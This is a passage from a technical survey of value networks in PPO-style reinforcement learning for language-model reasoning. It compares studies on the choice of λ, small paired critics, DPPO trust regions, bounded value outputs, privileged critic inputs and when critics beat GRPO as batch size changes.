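Their PPO was also less plain than its name suggests. The value network received 12 updates for each policy update, at five times the policy's learning rate. The policy generated 64 responses to each prompt, so the value network trained on many outcomes for the same problem. They also rescaled the advantages in every batch.

Because λ was 1, the value network served only as a baseline. For each of the 64 responses to a prompt, the average reward of the other 63 would also have been an excellent estimate of the prompt's value. Hu and colleagues' result shows that PPO with a value network can work on long reasoning, but because they didn't test that alternative, it doesn't show that the network made the policy better.

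Other choices contributed. Training on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set soon stopped helping, while larger and more varied sets kept improving results. Removing the KL penalty sped up training and raised final accuracy.

Open-Reasoner-Zero's training did not collapse, which helps explain why VAPO depends on pretraining the value network. VAPO started the value network from a reward model, and the policy bootstrapped from its predictions. Open-Reasoner-Zero started from a language model that had never learned to score complete responses, and with λ = 1 the value network's early mistakes added only noise. Pretraining is probably much less important in Open-Reasoner-Zero's setup, though no one has varied the starting model and λ separately to check.

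### Two small value networks

Even with better predictions, the value network is still a second large network that takes memory and compute to train. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tried replacing it with much smaller networks in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026).

A single value network with 0.6 billion parameters could train a policy with 8 billion, but the results were worse than with a value network of the policy's size. The usual remedy in other areas of reinforcement learning is to average the predictions of several networks. If two networks make errors of equal variance with correlation $\rho$, averaging multiplies that variance by $(1+\rho)/2$, which halves it when the errors are independent. But both networks here started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same responses, so their predictions were almost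 identical and averaging helped little.

To make the two networks differ, the researchers trained each on a different half of the responses to each prompt, or 16 of 32. Both networks see every problem, so neither specializes in particular kinds of question. The program averages their predictions to compute the advantages, with λ = 1 in the listed settings for 4- and 8-billion-parameter policies.

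With a 14-billion-parameter policy, one 1.7-billion-parameter value network wasn't enough, but two were. Two 4-billion-parameter networks gave the best results, averaging about three points above GRPO across four maths benchmarks. At the earlier estimate of 16 bytes per parameter, two 1.7-billion-parameter networks need about 54 GB, while a value network the size of the policy needs 224 GB. Measured peak memory fell by about 20%, and each step was about 20 seconds faster.

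The method also uses the disagreement between the two networks to change the policy update. It skips the 20% of prefixes on which they agree most, on the theory that there is little left to learn there. PPO implementations can add an entropy bonus to keep the policy's choices varied, and the method withholds this bonus from the 20% of prefixes on which the networks disagree most. The researchers found that many tokens there, such as interjections, were irrelevant to the reasoning.

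In tests that reused each response four times, skipping the prefixes with the most agreement raised accuracy by about 6 points, and restricting the entropy bonus raised it by about 7. Each gain is larger than the method's final lead over GRPO, which had neither change. The tests used different settings from the final comparison, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but much of the lead could come from selecting tokens rather than from better advantages. *Segment Policy Optimization* had found a similar effect when it excluded confident tokens from GRPO's update. Unlike excluding individual tokens, skipping a prefix removes all of its possible next tokens, so the baseline still cancels at every remaining prefix.

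Larger value networks steadily improved the policy in these experiments. That seems to conflict with the test by Shan and colleagues, in which the prediction error was about the same from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But Shan and colleagues trained their networks on one fixed policy, while the networks in these experiments had to keep up with a changing one, and a larger network might adapt faster. All the experiments used Qwen3 models and responses of at most about 8,000 tokens. The researchers say that more random seeds would strengthen the evidence.

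### Limiting the change in probability

PPO's clipping rule, which isn't directly connected to the value network, may also cause instability. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on the probability ratio treats rare and common tokens very differently.

Suppose an update raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is 100, far outside PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, although the probability has changed by less than 0.01. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is within the range, although the probability has changed by 0.19. PPO therefore slows the learning of rare tokens, which may express new ideas, and allows large changes to common ones.

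The problem gets worse when one program generates the text and another computes the updates, as is usual in large training systems. Small numerical differences between the two programs can substantially change a rare token's probability ratio, even before training has changed the policy.

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) limits the change in the distribution of next tokens instead. One measure of that change is the total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all tokens. Computing it exactly for a large vocabulary is expensive, so the simplest version looks only at the sampled token and requires

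$$\left|\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)\right| \le \delta .$$

In PPO's formula, this replaces the fixed $\epsilon$ with $\delta/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the policy could raise the pairing idea's probability from 1/3 to 0.43, where PPO would stop at 0.4. It could raise a token's probability from 0.0001 to about 0.1, but lower one from 0.99 only to 0.89. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) explains that DPPO, like PPO's clipping, allows updates that bring a probability back within the limit.

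The paper that introduced DPPO also proves a lower bound on how much an update improves the policy. The bound subtracts a term that grows with $T(T-1)$ times the square of the largest total variation, where $T$ is the maximum response length. With rewards between 0 and 1, 1,000 tokens and a largest total variation of 0.1, that term is about 20,000. The bound therefore gives a reason to limit total variation, but it doesn't guarantee that updates of a practical size improve the policy.

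DPPO trained more stably than GRPO with ratio clipping and reached higher AIME scores on a 30-billion-parameter model. DPPO works with any estimate of the advantages, so if a study adds both DPPO and a better value network, some of the gain may come from DPPO.

### Bounded values and raw advantages

Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO), from August 2026, includes more careful comparisons. Qi and colleagues added its changes one at a time in the small test described earlier, on 1,460 problems that their model could already solve. The first change, DPPO, prevented the collapse at λ = 1. From the original run alone, a reader might have blamed the value network for that collapse.

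They then used λ = 0.99 as a deliberate stress test. To keep predictions within the possible range of rewards, they passed the scalar head's output $z$ through a function that can't leave it:

$$\hat V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right).$$

For rewards of 0 or 1, an output of $z = 0$ gives a value of 0.5 and $z = 1$ gives 0.75. The bound also limits the advantages, because GAE subtracts the current prediction from a weighted average of later predictions and the final reward. If all of these lie between 0 and 1, the advantage lies between −1 and 1 for any λ.

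After bounding the values, they trained the network on observed rewards, as VC-PPO does. They also stopped rescaling the advantages. Many PPO programs subtract the batch's average advantage and divide by its standard deviation, so the advantages in every batch have the same spread. Suppose the policy succeeds on every prompt with probability $p$ and the value network correctly predicts $p$. With λ = 1, a failure should have an advantage of $-p$, but the rescaling turns this into

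$$\frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} .$$

At a success rate of 98%, the rescaling changes a failure's advantage from −0.98 to −7. At 99.9%, the rescaled advantage is about −32. Updates should become smaller as the policy approaches a 100% success rate, but the rescaling prevents this and magnifies any remaining errors. In the small test, removing the rescaling gave about the same training reward and better accuracy on AIME 2025, which was not part of the training data.

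The last change was the length-adaptive λ, with α = 0.4. A fixed λ of 0.99 raised the training reward fastest, but accuracy on AIME declined after an early peak. With λ = 1, accuracy didn't decline, but training was slower. The adaptive λ made training faster than λ = 1 did and limited the decline in accuracy.

This small test is good for finding faults in the training method but less useful for choosing settings. The policy attempted each problem about 1,050 times on average, over 1,500 iterations with 1,024 responses each. Few real training runs repeat problems so often, so a setting that limits memorization here may make little difference elsewhere.

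The larger tests compared BPCO with two baselines. The first was Dr. GRPO with 16 responses per prompt. The second, like BPCO, used a value network with preliminary training, observed rewards as targets and length-adaptive λ, but it left the network's output unbounded and rescaled the advantages. All three methods used DPPO and the same number of responses per iteration, so any difference between BPCO and the second baseline comes from BPCO's bounded output and raw advantages.

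| Task | BPCO against the other value-network method | BPCO against Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 40,300 maths problems, 1.5-billion-parameter model | better | better |
| 17,000 maths problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B | better | better |
| 17,000 maths problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | better | about equal |
| Open-ended prompts, 4-billion-parameter model | faster, slightly better at the end | faster, about equal at the end |

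The two Qwen3-30B-A3B models each have 30 billion parameters but use about 3 billion for each token. On the version that had already been finetuned, the other value-network method stopped improving on AIME 2025 after about 100 steps. On the open-ended prompts, a separate language model scored the responses against criteria written for each prompt.

BPCO's value network also had a higher explained variance than the other network on the 40,300 problems, measured against observed rewards. This is the most direct evidence that the repairs improved the predictions themselves. But as the earlier example with easy and hard prompts showed, a network can raise its explained variance just by predicting more accurately how hard each prompt is.

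Qi and colleagues tested the bound and the raw advantages separately, starting from a version that also gave the value network the reference answer. Removing the bound slowed training and lowered accuracy on AIME. Rescaling the advantages again did only modest harm, and Open-Reasoner-Zero had trained successfully with rescaling. The bound therefore seems to matter more at this scale, at least when λ is below 1.

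The result against Dr. GRPO has more possible explanations. BPCO samples one response per prompt, so with the same number of responses it trains on 16 times as many different problems in each iteration. That variety could help the policy even if the advantage estimates were no better. VAPO scored five points lower with one response per prompt, which suggests the opposite, but BPCO's value network may depend less on repeated attempts at the same problem. The comparison also leaves out the memory and computation needed to train the value network. The bound requires a known range of rewards, which a learned reward model may not have.

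### Should the policy use λ = 1?

These methods differ most clearly in their choice of λ for the policy. Yuan and colleagues found that 0.99 was far better than 1, and VAPO improved further with λ still below 1. Hu and colleagues, however, found that 1 was better than 0.95. In their test, the training reward rose quickly to about 0.8 with λ = 1, while with 0.95 it rose slowly and fluctuated, and response lengths became unstable. λ = 1 also did better in the earlier comparisons by Ahmadian and colleagues and by DeepSeek.

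Differences between the value networks could explain much of this disagreement. Yuan and colleagues varied λ with a network that they had pretrained and were training on observed rewards. The studies that favoured λ = 1 used networks without those repairs, or at least without the pretraining. In some PPO implementations, lowering λ also changes the value network's targets, so a poor result at 0.95 may come from bad targets as well as from biased advantages. BPCO's small test fits this explanation, since λ = 0.99 was unstable with an unbounded network but worked after the repairs.

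But the explanation doesn't account for why VC-PPO's run with λ = 1 reached only 29.4% while Open-Reasoner-Zero reached 48.1% with the same λ and base model. Differences in data, context length and batch design could all have contributed. Open-Reasoner-Zero used large batches and updated its policy only once per batch, which makes noise matter less, so it had less to gain from a lower λ.

A rough calculation suggests that the choice between the value network's predictions and observed rewards could depend on the amount of data. When the true value is 0.5, a single observed reward has a variance of 0.25. The repaired value network that Shan and colleagues tested had a mean squared error of 0.067, so its predictions were closer to the true value, on average, than a single reward. If the policy makes the same kind of choice four times, averaging the four rewards reduces their variance to 0.0625,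 which is about as good as the network. With more examples, the average reward is more accurate than the network, which tends to repeat the same error.

The real break-even point is probably later than four, because errors that the network makes equally for all possible next tokens cancel in the update. How much later depends on the fraction of the error that is shared, which none of the studies that varied λ measured.

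## Does a value network improve with extra information or reasoning?

The repairs described so far leave the value network with the same input as the policy, the prompt and the prefix. But developers discard the value network after training, so they can also give it information the policy will never have, such as the correct answer. Researchers call this privileged information. A value network can also generate reasoning before it outputs a value, which adds computation rather than information.

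### What may the value network see?

With λ = 1, the value network's prediction is only a baseline, and a baseline adds no bias as long as it doesn't depend on the next token. Venkatraman and colleagues extend this rule to extra information $z$. It is enough that $z$ is independent of the next token once the prefix is given, because the average then splits into two factors, one of which is zero:

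$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat V(s_t,z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\mid s_t\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat V(s_t,z)\mid s_t\right]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\mid s_t\right] = 0 .$$

A reference answer meets this condition because it exists before the policy writes anything, but the response's later tokens don't. Suppose the value network could read the last line of each attempt to sum 1 to 346. It would output 1 if the line contained 60,031 and 0 otherwise, which is the reward. Its explained variance would be perfect, but every advantage would be 0, so the policy would never learn to pair the numbers. The condition also rules out the response's reward and any later feedback on it, such as compiler output.

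A value network can also take as input other responses to the same prompt and their rewards, because the policy samples the responses independently. This no longer holds if the program discards groups whose rewards are all the same. Suppose the network is given seven failed responses from a group of eight. The program keeps the group only if the eighth succeeds, so the network would learn to output 1 for the eighth, and the rare success would get an advantage of 0.

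Self-distillation shows the same kind of information, either the answer or feedback on the finished response, to a copy of the policy and trains the policy to imitate that copy. This allows it to use feedback that a baseline can't use, but it changes what training optimizes. Venkatraman and colleagues warn that the copy may rely on the answer in ways that the policy can't reproduce.

### Why would it help?

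Extra information can't make the best possible prediction less accurate. Venkatraman and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both start from this fact, and Liang and colleagues conclude that ordinary value networks are limited partly by missing information. For maths problems, however, neither the correct answer nor other responses to the same prompt would make the best possible prediction more accurate. The prompt already determines the correct answer, so seeing the answer doesn't change the true value of any prefix, as Qi and colleagues point out. Seeing other responses doesn't change it either, because once we know the policy and the prefix, they add no information about how this response will end.

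A perfect value network would therefore gain nothing from either, but a real one gains because the prediction becomes easier. The network no longer has to work out the answer itself, and other responses show what the current policy can do, which helps if the network's parameters lag behind the policy.

Even a value network that predicts perfectly from the policy's input can improve with extra information if that input leaves something out. Venkatraman and colleagues trace the idea to work on simulated robots, where the value network saw the simulator's full state and the policy saw only images. For a language-model agent, the extra information might be the contents of a file it hasn't opened yet.

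### Le Critique's experiments

Venkatraman and colleagues, at Mistral AI and Mila in Montreal, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with three baselines: the group's average reward, an ordinary value network and a privileged value network. They used λ = 1 throughout, so the privileged network's extra information could help only by reducing noise. They chart the final rewards without printing the values, so the table gives only their order.

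| Task | Extra information | Responses per prompt | Final reward, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym (generated puzzles) | correct answer | 1 | privileged, ordinary |
| Reasoning Gym | correct answer | 8 | privileged, ordinary, group average |
| CodeIO (predicting a program's input or output) | three other responses and their rewards | 4 | privileged, group average, ordinary |
| Sudoku | solved grid | 4 | privileged, group average, ordinary |

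The privileged network performed best in every comparison. CodeIO is perhaps the most useful case for developers, because its extra information was only the rest of the group, which is available for any task with several responses per prompt.

The gain over the ordinary network was largest on Sudoku and smallest on Reasoning Gym with eight responses, and so was the improvement in explained variance. Given the solved grid, the value network can judge a move by comparing the new number with the one in the same cell of the solution, instead of solving much of the puzzle itself. Sudoku responses were also the longest, at up to 32,768 tokens over many turns, so there was probably more noise to remove.

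These results are rewards on the training tasks, averaged over two or three runs, so they don't show whether the policies also improved on new problems. The value networks had only 20 updates before the policy started learning. Longer pretraining might help the ordinary network catch up.

In a separate test on Reasoning Gym, lowering the policy's λ from 1 to 0.999888 clearly raised the reward with both kinds of value network. With this λ, the final reward still has a weight of 40% at the first token of an 8,192-token response. Most earlier comparisons tested no λ between 0.99 and 1, the range where a little bootstrapping may help.

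### Mixing the value network with the group average

On CodeIO and Sudoku, the ordinary value network did worse than the group average. Venkatraman and colleagues' second method, TETHER, combines the two in one baseline:

$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\,\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i} R_j + \rho\,\hat V(s_{i,t}).$$

The first part is RLOO's baseline, the average reward of the other responses. It is a value estimate in its own right. Every response starts from the same prompt $x$ and has an expected reward of $V^{\pi}(x)$, so

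$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i} R_j \;\Big|\; x\right] = V^{\pi}(x).$$

We can therefore think of it as a privileged value function that sees only the other responses' rewards and has nothing to learn.

The weight $\rho$ starts at 0, so training begins with the group average. After each batch, the program finds the $\rho$ that would have predicted that batch's rewards with the smallest squared error, and moves the current $\rho$ 5% of the way towards it. The new $\rho$ is not used until the next batch, because otherwise the baseline would depend on the rewards of the responses it is applied to. The group average also has to leave out the response's own reward. Otherwise the average would contain part of the number it is meant to predict, and the fit would give it too much weight.

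Mixing helps when the two estimates make different errors. With three other responses and a success rate of 0.4, the group average estimates the prompt's value with a mean squared error of 0.08. Suppose the value network's mean squared error is 0.067, as in the audit by Shan and colleagues. If the errors are independent and average zero, the best $\rho$ is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.067), or 0.54, and the mixture's mean squared error is 0.036, about half that of either estimate alone.

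TETHER beat the ordinary value network on all four tasks tested: Reasoning Gym, CodeIO, Sudoku and MiniF2F, a set of theorems to prove in the formal language Lean. It beat the group average on Reasoning Gym and MiniF2F, roughly matched it on CodeIO and did worse on Sudoku. Oddly, $\rho$ settled at its highest level on Sudoku, where the ordinary value network had done worst. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that the network becomes useful later in training, but that relying on it from the start holds the policy back early and the policy never fully recovers. They didn't test TETHER with a privileged value network.

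*EVPO* instead chooses one baseline for each batch. According to Venkatraman and colleagues, it computes the value network's explained variance on the batch, then uses the network if the result is positive and the group average otherwise. They argue that blending the two baselines with an ideal $\rho$ can't predict rewards worse than the better baseline does alone, since $\rho$ could always be 0 or 1. They concede that a hard choice may work better when batches are too small to fit $\rho$ reliably or when the value network changes quickly. They compare the two methods in theory but not in experiments.

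The threshold of zero also seems too low. Positive explained variance means that the value network predicts rewards better than a single average for the whole batch, but the alternative to the network is a separate average for each prompt. In the earlier example with easy and hard prompts, the average of a large group would explain about 81% of the variance in rewards, yet *EVPO* would still use a value network that explains 10%.

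### Reference answers and overfitting

Qi and colleagues gave BPCO's value network the reference answer in their small test with 1,460 maths problems. The training reward rose faster and more steadily, and explained variance increased. Accuracy on AIME 2025 also rose faster at first, but peaked and began to fall earlier than without the answer. The policy attempts these problems so often that a method that learns faster may overfit sooner.

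With 40,300 problems, showing the value network the reference answer sped up training and improved accuracy on AIME 2025. Official solutions also helped a little, although only 7,300 of the problems had them. On the open-ended prompts, showing the value network the grading criteria raised its explained variance but didn't improve the policy. Qi and colleagues suspect that the task was too simple for the extra information to matter.

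Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ReDiPPO*, measured how much the reference answer contributes on its own. They trained two value networks, one with the answer and one without, both on observed rewards with λ = 1. The network that sees the answer provides the baseline. The absolute difference $e$ between the two predictions then sets a weight for each token's advantage:

$$w = \text{clip}\left(1 + \frac{e-\mu_e}{\sigma_e},\; 0.5,\; 2\right),$$

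where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the average and standard deviation of $e$ over the batch. Tokens count for more where knowing the answer changes the prediction most. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| Policy | PPO | With the answer | With the answer and weights | Best method without a value network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 53.66% | 54.77% | 56.03% | 54.46% |
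| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.71% | 73.29% | 73.90% | 73.15% |
| OLMo3-7B-Instruct | 39.51% | 40.54% | 41.13% | 40.47% |

The answer alone improved on PPO by 0.6 to 1.1 points, which was just enough to match the best method without a value network. The rest of ReDiPPO's lead came from the weights. The weights depend on the prefix and not on the next token, so the baseline still cancels. But they change how much each part of a response counts, so the update is no longer the gradient of the expected reward. They also require the second value network, which made each training step 24% slower than PPO for the Instruct model and 16% slower for the Thinking model.

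Giving the value network the reference answer improved its predictions mostly near the end of a response. In the last tenth, explained variance rose from 0.19 to 0.55 for the Instruct model and from 0.21 to 0.80 for the Thinking model. This makes sense because by then the policy has often written its result, which the network can compare with the reference. In the summing problem, knowing that the answer is 60,031 lets the network check the multiplication but is little help in judging whether pairing the numbers was a good idea. That may be why the large improvement in explained variance raised accuracy only slightly.

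A full solution should help a value network judge the middle of a response more than the answer alone does. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had a much larger model write a solution to each problem. The value network given the solution was better at identifying correct responses from their middle sections, but the one given only the answer was better in the last fifth. The policy trained with the answer-only value network scored slightly higher on AIME 2024, 59.6% against 58.5%, in a single run of each. Zhang and colleagues suggest that seeing one solution may make the value network underrate other valid approaches.

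### Showing the value network other attempts

Liang and colleagues' method, πPPO, shows the value network two of the policy's other attempts at the same problem, rather than relying on a single written solution. Normally one attempt is right and one is wrong, and both are labelled. If all the other attempts succeeded, the network gets two successes, and if they all failed, it gets two failures and the reference answer.

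The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, with λ = 1 for every method that uses a value network.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.5% | 47.9% |
| VAPO | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| GRPO | 45.2% | 48.3% |
| DAPO | 46.2% | 49.3% |
| πPPO | 50.3% | 51.6% |
| πPPO with only the reference answer | 45.6% | 48.5% |
| πPPO without the right and wrong labels | 44.1% | 48.8% |
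| πPPO with two attempts of the same outcome | 43.6% | 48.6% |

With only the reference answer, the method gained 2.1 and 0.6 points over PPO, similar to ReDiPPO's gains. The full method gained 6.8 and 3.7. Most of that gain disappeared without the labels, or when both attempts had the same outcome, so the useful part seems to be the contrast between a right attempt and a wrong one. Such a pair could show the value network which mistake the current policy tends to make on the problem.

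The predictions also improved. At the last position measured, the mean squared error fell from about 0.15 with PPO to 0.05, and the network identified the better of two prefixes from different responses 94% of the time instead of 78%. But it was still poor at identifying which steps mattered. For the most common kinds of reasoning step, the correlation between predicted and sampled changes in value rose only from near zero to about 0.2.

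πPPO also worked with small value networks. With one of 0.6 billion parameters, the 4-billion-parameter policy reached 47.8%, still ahead of DAPO. With one of 1.7 billion, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached 49.9%. Both small networks had higher explained variance than PPO's full-sized ones. πPPO needs no extra responses, but its value network has to read about three times as much text.

### Value networks that reason first

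Shan and colleagues tried to improve the predictions with more computation. They had argued that some values are too hard to compute in a single pass through a network, so their method, Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC), uses a value network that keeps the language model's usual output layer and generates reasoning before each prediction. The network reads a partial solution, generates about 300 tokens of reasoning, and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10 to get the value. It does this once for each segment of about 120 tokens.

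The prompt also includes the policy's size and its recent average reward. The network reasons only from this information and the text so far, so its reasoning meets the same condition as a reference answer and adds no bias at λ = 1.

Training has three stages. The network first learns to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, which mainly keeps its own reasoning at a steady length. It then learns by reinforcement learning while the policy is frozen, with a reward of

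$$1-(R-\hat v)^2$$

for each prediction $\hat v$, where $R$ is the reward that the response received. This favours honest probabilities. If the true value is 0.9, a prediction of 0.9 earns 0.99 when the response succeeds and 0.19 when it fails, for an average of 0.91. A prediction of 1 earns 0.90 on average. In the last stage, the value network and the policy train together.

On partial solutions by the starting policy, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning network's mean squared error fell from 0.137 after imitation to 0.051 after reinforcement learning. The final error was 0.058 without the information about the policy and 0.056 without the imitation stage. An ordinary value network of the same size had an error of 0.067. The difference between the two networks was larger on unfamiliar problems. The reasoning network's error was 0.080 on MATH and 0.025 on AIME 2024, compared with 0.131 and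 0.052 for the ordinary network. Larger reasoning networks had smaller errors. When choosing the best of eight possible next segments, the reasoning network was right 33% of the time and the ordinary one 20%.

The policy improved much less. Shan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps and measured average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| Method | First run | Average of three runs |
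|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.22% | 49.96% |
| RLOO | 49.93% | – |
| VC-PPO, ordinary value network | 50.39% | 50.85% |
| GenAC | 51.90% | – |

GenAC led VC-PPO by 1.5 points in the first run, but it led VC-PPO's three-run average by only about 1 point and its best run by 0.7. Shan and colleagues ran GenAC once. GenAC's entire lead over VC-PPO's average comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and the two methods are about equal on the other four benchmarks. The lead was still growing when training stopped, so longer runs might separate them more clearly.

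They used λ = 1 for the policy, so better predictions could only make the updates less noisy. The reasoning network's better ranking of segments might matter more with a lower λ, which they didn't try.

The extra text increases the computation GenAC needs. Shan and colleagues count 10 units of computation per response token for PPO's policy and 8 for its value network. GenAC's value network also processes 300 tokens of its own for every 120 in the response. That is 3.5 times as many tokens in total, so it uses 28 units instead of 8. Each iteration therefore takes 38/18, or about 2.1, times as much computation as PPO. Including the preliminary training, a full run takes 4.5 times as much as GRPO.

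Making 10 predictions per 4,000-token response instead of 33 would reduce the compute for each iteration to about 1.3 times that of PPO, though Shan and colleagues calculated this without testing how the policy would perform. The actual compute could also be higher than their estimate, which counts the text of each response only once. The value network receives a separate prefix for every prediction, so it has to process the early part of a response many times unless the program can reuse its work on the text the prefixes share.

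## When is a value network worth its cost?

A value network takes memory and computation at every update, and its main benefit is to make the update less noisy. Averaging over more responses also reduces this noise, so the network's worth should depend on how many responses each update already uses. Most comparisons of PPO and GRPO test only one batch size. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) varied the batch size, the amount of bootstrapping and the task together. It found that value networks help most when batches are small, and that their advantage extends to larger batches on longer and more complex tasks.

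### Alignment and noise scale

A larger batch reduces the variance of an update but not its bias. To compare variance and bias on one scale, Wei and colleagues consider only the update's direction, because the overall size of the gradient has little effect on the updates made by Adam and similar optimizers. They compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

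Two numbers then describe each method. If $\hat g$ is the update estimated from one response and $g$ is the true policy gradient, the alignment $c$ and the noise scale $v$ are

$$c = \cos\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat g],\, g\right), \qquad v = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)}{\lVert \mathbb{E}[\hat g] \rVert^2}.$$

The alignment measures how closely the average update's direction matches the true gradient's. The noise scale is the variance of a single response's update divided by the squared length of the average update.

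In the problem of summing 1 to 346, suppose the policy has two parameters, one for the log-odds of pairing the numbers and one for the log-odds of multiplying correctly after pairing them. The true gradient is 0.167 for the first and 0.03 for the second. If λ is 0 and the value network outputs 0.6 instead of 0.9 after the pairing step, the average update is 0.1 for the first parameter and 0.03 for the second. The alignment is still 0.994, because the error mostly makes the update smaller. But if the network outputs 0.4 for every prefix, the average update is 0 for the first parameter and 0.03 for the second, and the alignment falls to 0.18. The policy would learn to multiply correctly more often but not to pair the numbers, however many responses it sampled.

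With $B$ responses in a batch, noise raises the average squared length of the update by a factor of $1 + v/B$. The part that points along the true gradient stays the same on average. Dividing that part by the typical length gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos(\hat g_B,\, g)\right] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + v/B}} .$$

The approximation is good when the length of the update doesn't vary much from batch to batch. If $B$ is much smaller than $v$, the cosine is about $c\sqrt{B/v}$, so quadrupling the number of responses doubles it. If $B$ is much larger than $v$, the cosine is already close to $c$, and adding responses barely increases it.

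When GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, it has an alignment of 1, since including a response's own reward in the group average only shrinks the update. PPO with λ = 1 also has an alignment of 1, apart from small effects of rescaling the advantages. With a lower λ, errors in the value network's predictions can reduce PPO's alignment.

### Where the two methods cross

PPO has the better direction at small batch sizes if its noise scale is low enough to make up for its lower alignment. Setting the two approximations equal gives the batch size at which GRPO catches up:

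$$B^* = \frac{c_{\text{PPO}}^2\, v_{\text{GRPO}} - c_{\text{GRPO}}^2\, v_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}^2 - c_{\text{PPO}}^2} .$$

Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 1,000. Then $B^*$ is (0.64 × 1,000 − 100)/(1 − 0.64), or 1,500.

| Responses per update | Expected cosine, PPO | Expected cosine, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
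| 128 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

In this example, GRPO needs about 560 responses to match the direction that PPO gets from 128.

Less bootstrapping moves the crossover to a larger batch. If PPO's alignment is 0.95 and its noise scale is 200, the curves cross at about 7,200 responses. Beyond that point GRPO's lead in cosine can't exceed 0.05, so the trained policies might be hard to tell apart. With λ = 1 both alignments are 1 and the curves never cross, but PPO's lead shrinks towards zero as the batch grows.

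Longer tasks should also delay the crossover, because the gradient estimate gets noisier with more actions. If the only reward is a number between 0 and 1 at the end, the variance of the estimate grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. Doubling both noise scales in the example would double the crossover to 3,000 responses. However, the variance may grow more slowly than this limit, and the magnitude of the true gradient may also change with task length.

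### How Wei and colleagues compared the methods

The comparison took more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

| | Control tasks | Maths | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | small network | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Maximum length | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 64 turns, 65,536 tokens |
| Responses per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128, 512 or 2,048 |
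| Policy updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Runs of each configuration | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The control tasks were Pendulum, in which the policy swings a pole upright and balances it, and HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. Wei and colleagues gave the reward only at the end of each episode, as in most language-model training. The terminal agents typed commands into an isolated computer, and hidden tests scored the result.

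PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective, so they differed mainly in how they computed advantages. PPO used length-adaptive λ with α set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. At the first token of a long response, these settings give the observed reward a weight of about 0.005%, 14% or 51% in the advantage estimate. In the language-model runs, the value network received preliminary training and privileged information, and its training targets were observed rewards.

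### PPO's lead shrinks as batches grow

The next table shows the batch size at which GRPO caught up. "Ahead" means a difference of more than twice its standard error.

| Task | Most bootstrapping (α = 0.1) | α = 0.5 | Least bootstrapping (α = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
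| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO ahead at 65,536 | tied at 65,536 | tied at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | tied at 16,384 | PPO still ahead at 16,384 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | no PPO lead from 256 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |
| Maths | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | no PPO lead from 1,024 | no PPO lead from 256 |
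| Terminal agents | not tested | tied at 2,048 | tied at 2,048 |

The pattern fits the formula. GRPO catches up with PPO later when tasks are longer, and later on HalfCheetah than on Pendulum, which has fewer inputs and controls. GRPO usually overtakes PPO that bootstraps heavily, but often only matches PPO that bootstraps less.

In maths, the best PPO variant led GRPO by 2.7 points with 4 responses per update and by 1.9 with 16. With 4,096, GRPO and the two PPO variants with less bootstrapping were within 0.1 points of each other, at about 48% average accuracy. The differences were larger for terminal agents. The scores below are averages over Terminal-Bench 2.1 and TB-Lite, on which the model scored 18.0% before training.

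| Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO's lead reaches 5.9 points at a batch size of 512 and disappears at 2,048. Each configuration was trained only once, so the standard errors reflect variation between repeated tests of the same model but not between training runs. Still, PPO led in all four comparisons at the two smaller batch sizes, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

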